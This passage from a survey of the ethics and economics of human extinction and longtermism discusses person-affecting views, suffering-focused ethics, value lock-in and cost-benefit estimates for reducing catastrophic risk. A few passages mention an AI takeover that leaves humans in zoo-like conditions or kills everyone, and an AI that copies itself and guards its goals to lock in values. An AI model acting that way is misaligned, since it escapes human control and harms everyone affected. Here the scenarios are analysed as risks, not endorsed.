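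Elizabeth Finneron-Burns uses a related idea to explain when it would be wrong to cause extinction. She starts from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that causing extinction can be wrong only because it would kill or hurt people, or traumatise those who saw it coming. Extinction would also prevent future lives and end civilisation, but she thinks neither of these effects can make causing it wrong, because only existing people can object. In her view, if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered as a result, nobody would have been wronged.

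Beard and Kaczmarek reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) that nothing in Finneron-Burns's theory, or in a similar one by Johann Frick, rules out a claim to be brought into existence. But if people do have such claims, we fail to meet an unlimited number of them every day, and it is hard to believe that this is even slightly wrong. In any case, her conclusion is about wrongness, and an outcome could be worse even if nobody did anything wrong in bringing it about, as when an asteroid causes it.

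John Broome raised a more technical problem for the idea that adding good lives makes no difference. The numbers below show the lifetime well-being of two people.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 5 | Never exists |
| World 2 | 5 | 5 |
| World 3 | 5 | 6 |

If adding a good life leaves the world exactly as good as before, Worlds 2 and 3 are each exactly as good as World 1, and so exactly as good as each other. But World 3 is better for Beom-seok and worse for nobody. Defenders can avoid this problem by saying that a world with an extra good life is neither better nor worse than the world without it, nor exactly as good. The same may be true of a career in music compared with a career in law.

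### Happy lives and miserable lives

A simple person-affecting view also gives no clear reason to avoid creating miserable lives. If never being born is not worse for a happy person, it is hard to see how it could be better for a miserable one. Yet most people think a couple have a strong reason not to have a child they know would suffer terribly, while few think a couple are obliged to have a child who would be happy. Philosophers call this combination the procreation asymmetry: adding miserable lives makes the world worse, but adding happy lives does not make it better.

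The usual objection is that the asymmetry makes extinction desirable. In the invented future, the 99 billion good lives would carry no weight, while the 1 billion miserable ones would count against survival. Nils Holtug made this argument in 2004. Mogensen thinks it fails, and another small example illustrates the reason.

| | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
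| World B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| World C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World C is better than World B, since Csaba gains much more than Beom-seok loses. World B only adds good lives to World A, so A is not better than B. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B. So A is not better than C, even though C adds one miserable life and one happy life to A. The asymmetry therefore implies that adding a happy life, which it treats as neutral, can cancel out the badness of adding a miserable one.

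If the asymmetry is true, adding a good life can also cancel out a benefit to someone else. Suppose that Afryea's well-being rises from 5 to 6 while Beom-seok is born with a life worth 1. A world in which both have 5 would be better than this, since it is more equal and has a higher total. But that equal world is no better than one in which Afryea lives alone with 5, because it only adds a good life. So the world in which Afryea has 6 cannot be better than the one in which she lives alone either, even though she is better off in it. By the same reasoning, adding billions of happy lives might cancel out whatever else is good about humanity's survival. The asymmetry's main difficulty may therefore be that it implies too little about whether extinction would be bad.

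David Benatar goes further and argues that being born is always a harm, because the pain in a life counts against living it but the pleasure doesn't count in its favour. He makes an exception for a life with mild pleasure and no pain, which he thinks is no worse than never being born. Mogensen replies that a life with great happiness and a little pain is better than that mild, painless life. If so, the happier life can't be worse than never being born either, and most people's lives contain at least some happiness worth a little pain.

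### Humanity as something worth keeping

Frick shares much of the intuition that creating happy people does not in itself improve the world, but he still thinks we ought to ensure that humanity survives. *On the survival of humanity* (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to want it to last. Similarly, we protect a great painting because we value it, not to increase the number of paintings. This view fits the feelings of many people, who would hate humanity to end but have no wish for the largest possible population.

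The cancelling problem above applies to this view, and critics also doubt that humanity deserves to be valued in this way. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Mogensen adds that people who want to conserve valuable things should also mourn the species and ecosystems that humanity destroys.

Even if Frick is right, his argument gives no obvious reason to value humanity's survival in proportion to the number of future lives. A civilisation of ten billion people that lasts a million years might have more final value than one that lasts a thousand, but not necessarily a thousand times more. His view could therefore make extinction a great loss without supporting the enormous figures in expected-value estimates.

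### Views that put suffering first

Negative utilitarians count only suffering, or count happiness only to break ties. On this view, the invented future is worth at most −50 billion units, and less if the 99 billion happy people ever suffer. The best argument for the view is Karl Popper's observation that a person in agony has a claim on our help that a contented person who could be happier does not.

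R. N. Smart gave the standard objection to the view that only suffering matters in 1958. On that view, a person with a weapon that could kill everyone painlessly ought to use it, since everyone who lives on will suffer at some point. Mogensen notes that the argument has to include animals, because killing only humans might leave more suffering behind. Even with animals included, few philosophers can accept the conclusion. Many hold a milder view, that suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness. On this view, survival would be bad only if the future contained a good deal of suffering.

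Thornley's *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism suggests that people who don't regard extinction as a great loss can still try to prevent a future full of bad lives, for instance by influencing the goals of advanced AI. He says this matters on all plausible moral views. It does matter on the asymmetry and on negative utilitarianism, but a strict person-affecting view that ignores miserable lives as well as happy ones gives little reason to do it. That may be why hardly anyone holds the strict version.

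### Would the future contain more good than bad?

People who agree on how to weigh happiness and misery can still disagree about how much of each to expect. In 2011, Parfit wrote that our descendants might make the future very good, but he did not say that they would.

The best evidence for optimism is that most people say they are happy. In an international survey that Mogensen cites, about 84% said they were very or quite happy, including 32% who said they were very happy. People may exaggerate how happy they are, but they also generally try to improve their own lives and their children's, and technology gives them more power to do so. Far more people want to cause happiness than want to cause suffering for its own sake.

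Animals are the main reason to doubt that the present world is good. American farms raised nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, most of them in crowded sheds where many developed sores and blisters. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animal. Norwood and Lusk, who reviewed the conditions, disagree because the chickens have plenty of food and only about 5% die before slaughter.

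A rough calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. Such chickens live for only six or seven weeks, so about 1.1 billion would have been alive at any time, nearly four for each American. If a chicken's day is more than about a quarter as bad as an American's day is good, the chickens' misery outweighs the people's happiness, even without counting pigs or fish. Nobody knows how to measure this ratio, and the comparison could change completely if people stopped eating farmed meat.

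Wild animals are far more numerous, and their effect on the answer is harder to judge. Many species produce hundreds or thousands of young, nearly all of which die early, and some writers conclude that suffering predominates in nature. If they are right, humanity reduces suffering by destroying habitats. If most wild lives are worth living, that destruction does harm, though our descendants may also be the only beings able to protect life on Earth when the Sun becomes too bright in about a billion years. Only the difference humanity makes is relevant here. A pandemic that killed every human would leave most other animals alive, so suffering that would continue in the wild with or without us is not a reason to welcome our extinction.

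Digital minds could eventually outnumber all of these. If computers can be conscious, people could cheaply make and run enormous numbers of copies of a mind, and the copies' experiences might be much better or much worse than anything an animal can feel. Humanity's treatment of farm animals suggests that people might also mistreat minds they regard mainly as tools. Robin Hanson imagines an economy that relies heavily on copied human minds, many of which would exist for only minutes or hours to do a single task.

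MacAskill and Assadi also make a hopeful argument about designed minds in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They suggest that pain is easier to cause than joy because of how animals evolved. An animal can lose its whole future in a minute but can hardly ever gain as much in that time, so evolution made the threat of death feel terrible. People who design minds would not have to copy this, and might create minds whose joys are as intense as the worst human pain.

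A future that people shape deliberately seems more likely to be good than bad, because so many of them want it to be good. But its expected value could still be negative. If there is an 80% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 20% chance of a bad one worth −3, the expected value is 0.2. If the bad future is worth −5, the expected value is −0.2. Someone who expects digital minds to suffer on a vast scale in even a few possible futures could reasonably doubt that survival has positive expected value.

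Handfield argues that impartial reasons now favour prolonging the species but will probably one day favour ending it. The last generations would still have their own attachments and projects to live for, so they could face a tragic choice between these and the impartial good.

### Surviving and flourishing

Survival is necessary for humanity to flourish, but not sufficient. Levin, for example, imagines a few people living in zoo-like conditions after an AI takeover. Anyone who counts only the chance of survival would treat even that outcome as a success.

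The way people avoid extinction can also affect how well they live afterwards. Jeff McMahan discusses a young person who steps in front of a bus and dies. If the crash had been slightly less severe, she might have lived for a few painful weeks, but we judge what she lost by imagining her life with no crash at all. Mogensen recommends judging extinction the same way, by imagining that the threat never arose. This is sensible when judging how bad extinction would be, but it can overstate the value of a particular safeguard. DNA screening might stop a pandemic from starting. A bunker that saved 10,000 people from the same pandemic would leave them in a ruined world, and the value of saving them would depend on what they could rebuild.

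Perfectionists value great achievements in art, science and other pursuits, as well as happiness. Parfit thought this gave another reason to avoid extinction, since the greatest achievements may still be to come. But Thomas Hurka argues that an average is a more plausible measure of excellence than a sum. A film director's career can look less impressive if he keeps making mediocre films after his masterpieces. On this view, a long, comfortable and unremarkable future could similarly make human history as a whole less impressive.

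### Are likely futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

The difference between survival and flourishing would matter less in practice if nearly every future that avoided existential catastrophe were excellent. MacAskill and Assadi define Dichotomy as the claim that likely futures fall into two clusters, one with very high value and one with almost none, and that we cannot produce a future in between. If Dichotomy is true, someone who wants to improve the long-run future should concentrate on avoiding the low-value cluster, as Bostrom's Maxipok principle recommends. MacAskill and Assadi consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject them all.

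One defence is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become nearly as good as possible. A society that reaches, say, 1% of its potential value might go on to reach 90% or more. People could discover what is morally right and act on it. They might also run out of selfish uses for their money. Someone who owns a galaxy gains little from spending more on herself, so even a weak wish to do good could lead her to spend nearly all her money on doing good.

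MacAskill and Assadi reply that a powerful person might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change her mind. An immortal dictator could make the world anything from wonderful to horrific. Some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied, such as a desire to own as many stars as possible or to be richer than everybody else. Moral desires can also be mistaken. For example, rich people with sincere beliefs might fill the galaxy with temples to their god instead of creating anything of value.

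Another defence is that there is a limit to how good the world can be, and that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. If a hundred billion people were living happily and freely on an unspoilt Earth, hardly anyone would exchange that world for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. This can make it seem that such a world already has a large share of all possible value.

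Defending Maxipok by putting a limit on how good the future can be requires a limit low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that we have not approached it already. The defence also runs into a problem if badness has no limit, and ten times as many people in agony does seem about ten times as bad. People could eventually reach about 10²² star systems. Suppose happiness in a single system comes near the upper limit, while misery keeps adding up across all of them. Then even a 1 in 10²² chance that everything ends in torment would make humanity's survival bad on average, and someone who defended Maxipok in this way could end up favouring extinction.

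The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy is so much better than every other likely use that only a civilisation devoted to it would achieve much of the possible value. Dostoevsky said that a few seconds of the joy he felt during epileptic seizures were worth ten years of life. If the best possible experiences are thousands of times better than ordinary happiness, a civilisation of ordinarily happy people would have less than a thousandth of its potential value.

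The evidence for such large differences is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's sensations of light, sound and weight increase much more slowly than their physical causes, and pleasure may work similarly. Most people would also rather have ten years as good as the best moments of their lives than three days of the best possible experience followed by years of feeling nothing in particular. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided, but they point out that valuable arrangements of matter aren't necessarily unlikely to come about just because few possible arrangements are valuable. Almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car, but car factories routinely produce them because they are designed to.

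They also have two objections to Dichotomy that don't depend on how anyone defends it. The first is that different groups may divide the future among themselves. If a group that uses its resources in the best way controls 30% of the stars, the future could have about 30% of its potential value even if everything the others do is worthless. Giving that group a slightly larger share would then improve the future without preventing any catastrophe. This objection is convincing as long as the groups can stay at peace and the others don't create a lot of suffering.

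The other objection appeals to uncertainty. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably true, but gives some chance to theories on which futures vary smoothly in value, should expect a fair number of futures of intermediate value. A defender could reply that the best futures are so much better if Dichotomy is true that this case should dominate the decision. But by the same reasoning, an even more extreme theory should dominate instead, and so on with no natural place to stop.

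Together these arguments make it hard to be confident in Dichotomy, but they do not show that improving a surviving future is easy or that the improvement would last.

### Values and institutions that could become permanent

A defender of Maxipok could give up Dichotomy and argue that only an existential catastrophe has lasting effects. Dictatorships fall and moral fashions change, so the effects of trying to improve them would fade. MacAskill and Assadi reply that if only the end of civilisation is permanent, the priority should be to keep civilisation going, whether people or AI systems run it. Preventing an AI takeover would then matter much less, because a takeover would usually leave a civilisation of some kind.

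They also think the argument is mistaken, because new technology could make values and institutions permanent. They call this lock-in, meaning that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. Human rulers die and their successors change course, but an advanced AI system ordered to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store the copies in many places, and check them against the original to make sure its goals had not changed.

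Space settlement could have a similar effect. Stars are so far apart that a group might be able to defend its own system against a much stronger attacker. If so, whoever settled the stars first could keep them forever and preserve their own values and form of government there.

Lock-in could also turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. Suppose a dictator seizes power for ten years and uses that time to secure another twenty. If advanced AI arrives during those twenty years, he can use it to stay in power indefinitely. The effects of his coup could then last for millions of years instead of a generation.

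MacAskill and Assadi consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. That judgement depends heavily on AI systems being able to keep a goal fixed for vast periods while everything around them changes, which nobody has tested. A locked-in government would also face the long-run threats that worry Tarsney, including later extinction. But a modest chance of lock-in would justify some attention, since governments are likely to decide how to use advanced AI in any case.

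They suggest delaying permanent decisions and improving them. Major treaties on digital minds or space could expire unless governments renewed them, and a temporary ban could stop anyone from claiming other planets too early. Countries could share control over advanced AI so that no single state or company dominated. More public debate about ethics before decisions became permanent might also lead to better values. These measures would be worthwhile only if the people in charge used the delay well, and a treaty that expired at a bad moment could let a worse one replace it.

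### The 2025 debate

In 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether the next available person or donation should go to reducing the chance of extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive. The forum's *Discussion Thread* defines "we" as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and excludes from the second option any improvements that come from reducing extinction risk.

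Whether preventing extinction gains more than improving the futures in which humanity survives depends on how good those futures would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of extinction and that surviving futures reach 10% of their potential on average. Removing the whole risk would gain 5% of 10%, or 0.5% of humanity's potential. Raising the average from 10% to 11% would gain 95% of one point, or 0.95%, nearly twice as much. But if surviving futures reach 90% of their potential, removing the risk would gain 4.5%, almost five times as much as a one-point improvement.

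Several participants favoured work on preventing extinction because they doubted that anyone could reliably improve the distant future. One thought extinction was among the very few events whose effects would last. Another said that many ideals of a century ago now look bad, so he preferred to ensure there was a future without trying to decide what it should be like. He thought most moral views support preventing extinction and that no other plan for the future has such wide support.

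People who favor improving the future over preventing extinction argued that plenty of rich and influential people already worry about extinction, while few are working out how to live well with advanced AI. A critic pointed out that environmentalists, libertarians and almost every other political movement are also trying to improve the future. They replied that most of these movements assume the world will keep working roughly as it has for the past fifty years. This is a fair point about AI, but it doesn't show that the few people who do think about how AI could change the world know what to do.

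Participants also disputed the definition of "we". Under it, intelligent life from Earth would have survived if AI killed everyone but built its own civilisation, so preventing this would count as improving the future rather than preventing extinction. One participant found that so far from the ordinary meaning of "extinction" that he ignored the definition when he voted. An organiser then suggested counting such a takeover as extinction only if the AI had no conscious or morally valuable life. Another participant objected that people would disagree about which minds have moral value, and so about what they were voting on.

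A few participants thought the future would be bad on average, and that reducing the risk of extinction was therefore harmful. When someone asked why they didn't try to increase the risk instead, one answered that this would be hard to do without lying or killing people. Another suggested that they could persuade others to stop trying to prevent extinction, which requires neither.

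## Whether the lives of people now alive are reason enough

A pandemic ten years from now would kill people who are alive today, so even someone who gives the distant future no weight could have a strong reason to prevent it. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this reason is nearly always enough. Most projects that longtermists fund aim to stop a pandemic or a nuclear war in the next 10 to 30 years, and advanced AI may arrive within that time. Any of these might kill "you and everyone you know", so he saw little point in first persuading people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000. Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* makes much the same case.

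Alexander accepts that concern for the distant future could change some choices. Suppose a government can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, or have a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is equivalent to saving 100 million lives, counting only people alive at the time. Someone who also counts later generations would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander thinks such choices hardly ever arise, since nobody can end poverty for a billion people with certainty.

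If we count only people now alive, the value of avoiding the catastrophe falls from trillions of lives to eight billion, but the ways present actions can affect it stay the same. Eight billion deaths would still be an immense loss. Whether preventing them is the best use of money depends on how much it would cost.

### The price of one percentage point

If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, lowering its probability by one percentage point prevents 80 million deaths on average. Suppose the best health charities can save a life for $3,000. Saving 80 million lives at that price would cost $240 billion, so prevention saves more lives per dollar if lowering the probability by one percentage point costs less than that.

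Governments use a different standard. American agencies value a safety measure by what citizens would pay for it. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This amount is called the value of a statistical life. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save, on average, 330,000 of the country's 330 million people, which is worth $3.3 trillion at $10 million each.

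The table shows how both results change with the cost of reducing the risk. The last column counts only American lives.

| Cost of one percentage point | Cost per life, counting everyone now alive | Lives saved per dollar, compared with a $3,000 charity | Benefit to Americans per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $375 | 8 times as many | $1,100 |
| $240 billion | $3,000 | The same | $140 |
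| $1 trillion | $12,500 | About a quarter | $33 |
| $4 trillion | $50,000 | 6% | $8 |
| $33 trillion | $412,500 | Under 1% | $1 |

If the cost is between $240 billion and $33 trillion, the American government could justify the spending by its own rules, but a donor who wanted to save as many living people as possible would do better to buy bednets. People who say that the risk to the present generation is "enough" may mean enough by either standard.

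### Whether anyone can buy it at that price

A high risk of catastrophe does not show that the risk is cheap to reduce. *No, longtermism is not redundant* (2022), one of several replies to arguments like Alexander's, argues that nobody had given convincing estimates showing that an extra dollar for AI safety does more for people now alive than a dollar for health charities or campaigns against factory farming.

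Eli Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, estimated the cost per life saved by reducing the risk of catastrophe. For AI, he assumed a 10% risk and supposed that spending $3 billion over 30 years would cut it by a hundredth, to 9.9%. That comes to $375 per life, compared with $4,500 for a good health charity. For engineered pandemics, he assumed a 3% risk and started from Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption that $250 billion would cut the risk by a hundredth, which gives $104,167 per life. Because they had called their figure conservative, he took $1,000 per life as his best guess. Without that roughly hundredfold adjustment, pandemic work would cost more per life than the health charity in his comparison.

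Greaves and MacAskill guess that spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which implies a cost of $12,500 per living person saved. The estimates therefore fall on both sides of the break-even price, and some differ from it by a factor of ten or more. Lifland concluded that, if future people don't count, work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as the alternatives, give or take a factor of 100.

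Alexander had argued that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, that saving that many lives through charities would cost $30 million, and that the same money could probably buy a much larger reduction in risk. Lifland doubted the last claim. At $30 million per one-in-a-million reduction, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $3 billion. That is only three times the upper limit of a fund someone had proposed for the purpose, and estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

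Readers of Lifland's post gave two reasons to expect higher costs. One was that the first billion dollars goes to the best opportunities. If the world later spends tens or hundreds of billions, extra donations might achieve only a tenth or a hundredth as much. Lifland's $375 would then become $3,750, a little below his $4,500 for a good health charity, or $37,500, far above it. The other reason was that the risks Lifland considered are spread over a century. In fifty years about half of today's people will have died of something else, and the rest will have fewer years left to lose.

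*The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* gives an example with a much smaller effect. If $1 billion lowers one year's extinction risk from 0.0001 to 0.000099, it saves about 7,600 of the 7.6 billion people alive in 2018, at over $130,000 each. Anyone who counts only people alive in 2018 would place less value on the same reduction in 2028.

Alexander answered Lifland that ordinary people do not decide this way, and would not calculate before choosing between saving everyone they love and giving chickens bigger cages. But he also said that his own view depends on thinking extinction "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths", which gives up much of the original argument. The danger to living people is a good reason to care about extinction, but it does not reliably give a donor a reason to choose preventing extinction over preventing malaria.

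### Counting grandchildren

Many people care a great deal about their grandchildren but little about the year 30,000. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated the value of preventing extinction, assuming that everyone who lives in the next 120 to 180 years counts equally and nobody later counts. It compared projects by the years of healthy life they provide, and estimated that bednets provide about 19 years for every $1,000.

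At that rate, a year of healthy life costs about $52. Suppose eight billion people are alive at any time, those alive today have 40 years left on average, and humanity would otherwise last for the whole period. The break-even price of one percentage point is then as follows.

| Who counts | Years of life at stake | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 320 billion | $170 billion |
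| Everyone in the next 150 years | 1.2 trillion | $630 billion |
| Everyone in the next 2,000 years | 16 trillion | $8.4 trillion |
| Everyone in the next million years | 8,000 trillion | $4,200 trillion |

The first figure is lower than $240 billion because bednets mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Counting grandchildren makes preventing extinction nearly four times as valuable, but that is a small change compared with the uncertainty about how spending affects the risk. In Rethink Priorities' more plausible scenarios, $1 billion is expected to reduce the risk by 0.002 to 0.072 percentage points. At the bottom of that range, spending on preventing extinction does about two-thirds as much good as spending on bednets, and at the top it does 44 times as much. It does ten times as much good if $1 billion reduces the risk by about 0.015 points.

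Existential-risk projects can be compared with campaigns against keeping chickens in cages, as well as with bednets. Using its own estimates of how much chickens can suffer, Rethink Priorities found that these campaigns do more good per dollar than any of the existential-risk projects it considered plausible. With much lower estimates, the campaigns beat only the least effective of those projects.

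The result also changes if donors especially dislike the risk that their money will do nothing or cause harm. Some of the imagined projects had a 45% chance of raising the risk of catastrophe if they had any effect. Even a slight aversion made those projects worse than doing nothing. Projects that were 90% likely to have an effect, and 90% likely to help if they did, were still worth funding when the aversion was small to moderate.

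### What a government would pay for its own citizens

Economists who apply the government's standard get large sums without counting future generations. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades and the spending works, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year. Most versions of his fuller model justify spending at least 1% a year.

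*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches an even higher figure with a different method. Its imaginary planner values benefits 3% less for each year of delay, so people a century from now count for about a twentieth as much as people today. This planner would still give up at least 10% of all consumption every year to avoid a risk from AI of around 1%. But in return the planner gets complete safety and an AI boom in which the economy grows by 30% a year, and no real programme can guarantee either.

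Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, evaluate a more realistic programme. They ask whether the American government could justify it by the cost-benefit test that it already applies to road safety and pollution. They consider only catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people, and take their risks for the next hundred years from Ord: 5% for a full-scale nuclear war, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 10% for AI. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

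1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 ≈ 17%

If the risk is spread evenly, it is 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

The programme would pay for vaccines, protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that tests waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost at about $320 billion over ten years, nearly all of it for pandemics, and round it up to $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 points. They then calculate its value cautiously:

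1. If five of the world's nine billion people die in a catastrophe, removing 0.1 points of risk saves about 181,500 Americans on average.
2. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the government pays at once and the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost.

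These assumptions explain why $646 billion is much less than the $3.3 trillion above, which was based on everyone dying, a value of $10 million per life and no discounting. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the programme's effect, which would make the benefit over five times the cost. Also using the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate would make the benefit over twenty times the cost.

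The weakest number is the 0.1 points, which they support with a thought experiment. They think that, of all the ways the world might be given what we know, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. On their cautious figures, the programme must reduce the risk by at least 0.06 points to be worth its cost, so half the effect they assume would be too little. With the higher value per life and the lower discount rate, 0.025 points would be enough.

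The pandemic measures have firmer support, because they would also help against ordinary pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect the pandemic measures to cost less than that and to achieve more.

A donor would judge the programme differently. If it cuts the risk of losing five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves each life for $80,000, and even a cut of 0.5 points would mean $16,000 a life. Lifland made a similar objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument, saying that altruists should compare a project with the best way of doing good anywhere in the world, not with what the American government will pay. He is right about donors, but his objection does not affect the case for public spending, because a government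 that turns the programme down is unlikely to spend the $400 billion on bednets instead.

### Where longtermism would ask for more

Shulman and Thornley think a government that saw losing future generations as an overwhelming moral loss would go much further. It might build underground colonies whose residents never meet outsiders, or pay scientists to leave dangerous fields. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it from office.

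They also argue that the extra spending would make little difference, because each safeguard reduces the benefit of adding another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects over 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the other would remove only 0.25 more. Still, the second measure would halve the remaining risk, and that reduction could be worth almost any price to someone who values the whole future.

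Refuges are the main precaution that an ordinary cost-benefit test would miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $1 billion bunker would keep 10,000 people alive through a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening. It would save 100 lives on average, at $10 million each, which is a very poor price if only people now alive count. But if the survivors were sure to rebuild, and 200 billion more people then lived, the bunker would save 2 billion lives on average, at 50 cents each.

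Shulman and Thornley say that cost-benefit analysis can include what people will pay for moral reasons, for example to protect a wilderness they never expect to visit. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year each for refuges where people could survive a catastrophe, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley argue that longtermists should try to persuade citizens to pay more, but should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

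### How much more, if the long-term argument is right

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) assume that the usual argument for longtermism succeeds and ask how much people should do as a result. Minimal longtermism is the view that donors, talented people choosing careers and some policymakers should put significantly more into preventing technological catastrophes, which might take less than 2% of world GDP. Expansive longtermism is the view that there are many different ways to improve the far future, that effects on it determine the value of nearly every choice, and that this would remain true even if the world spent over half its income on such work. The usual argument supports only the minimal version. On the expansive version, even the choice of breakfast could matter for the far future, because a nutritious one makes someone slightly more productive, which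 affects economic growth.

They illustrate the difference with a simple model of diminishing returns. Each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, so an extra dollar does less good in proportion to how much people have already spent. The world now spends about 0.001% of GDP on preventing existential catastrophes. Giving everyone on Earth $500 a year, roughly what the poorest people live on, would take 4% of GDP. If an extra dollar for prevention now does k times as much good as an extra dollar for one of the poorest people, the best ratio of prevention to all other spending is

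k × 0.001% / 4% = k/4,000

so the best share of GDP for prevention is k/(4,000 + k).

| Good done by an extra dollar for prevention, compared with a dollar for the poorest | Best share of world GDP for prevention |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 0.25% |
| 100 times | 2.4% |
| 1,000 times | 20% |
| 10,000 times | 71% |

In the last case, everyone would have about $3,571 a year to live on. Greaves and Tarsney say some longtermists believe the ratio is 10 or less, while others believe it is 10,000 or more. Much of the disagreement comes from estimates of how many people will ever live, which differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

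The model fits badly with Shulman and Thornley's claim that cost-benefit spending would achieve most of the available risk reduction. Their programme costs $40 billion a year, about 40 times what the world spends now. Raising that to 2% of world GDP would multiply it by about another 50. If every doubling reduces risk equally, as the model assumes, the second increase would help about as much as the first. Greaves and Tarsney admit that the evidence for the model is weak, and it cannot hold at every level of spending, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

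They doubt that even a large commitment would mean everyone doing safety research and living on the bare minimum, because people would burn out or rebel. They think direct work on these risks would more likely soon run short of good projects, and that the next best way to protect the future would be competent government, good schools and a prosperous population, which people want anyway. They also distinguish what would be best from what anyone has a duty to do. Someone can believe that giving 99% of her income to the poor would do the most good without believing that she must.

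Valuing every generation equally does not automatically make preventing extinction the top priority. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) dispute that inference in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, using standard models of how populations change. Greaves and Tarsney themselves see some promise in investing money for future altruists and in settling space.

### Choices that depend on who counts

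If two projects affect only the probability of the same catastrophe, the better one is whichever lowers that probability more per dollar. The value of avoiding the catastrophe scales the benefits of both projects equally, so it doesn't change which is better. A biosecurity team choosing between two ways of screening DNA orders can therefore ignore the debate about future people, as long as its members agree that the catastrophe would be bad.

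How much one catastrophe matters compared with another depends on whether we count only people now alive. On Ord's figures, a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century. If it killed five billion people, that would be 250 million expected deaths. A 3% chance of an engineered pandemic that kills all eight billion comes to 240 million. Someone who counts only those deaths should care about the two almost equally. But Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at only 0.1%, so for someone who cares mainly about the long future, the pandemic is 30 times as important. The gap is smaller in practice, since a nuclear war could also leave humanity less able to survive later dangers.

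Some long-term work would do little for anyone now alive. *No, longtermism is not redundant* mentions efforts to shape the values of future societies and to prevent vast suffering in the distant future. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill makes a similar point about people using AI to lock in bad values, which he thinks accounts for a large share of the future's expected loss. Concern for one's own survival gives no reason to work on that problem. He also worries that people who join for their own safety will drift away if AI progress slows and the danger recedes.

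The sharpest conflict may be over how fast to develop AI. MacAskill warns that people who care only about the present generation might want to speed it up, because AI could let that generation live far longer if it went well. Suppose that safe, advanced AI would end death from ageing and disease, and that rushing would bring it ten years sooner. About 60 million people die each year, so rushing could save up to 600 million. Someone who counts only the eight billion people now alive should then accept up to 7.5 percentage points of extra extinction risk, while someone who also counts 10¹⁴ future lives should accept at most 0.0006 points.

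Even people who leave out future generations need not favour rushing AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises a 2024 model by Jones in which explosive growth from AI is worth a risk of extinction only if one of two conditions holds. Either each doubling of income must feel about as good as the last, however rich people become (a roughly logarithmic scale), or people must expect to live much longer.
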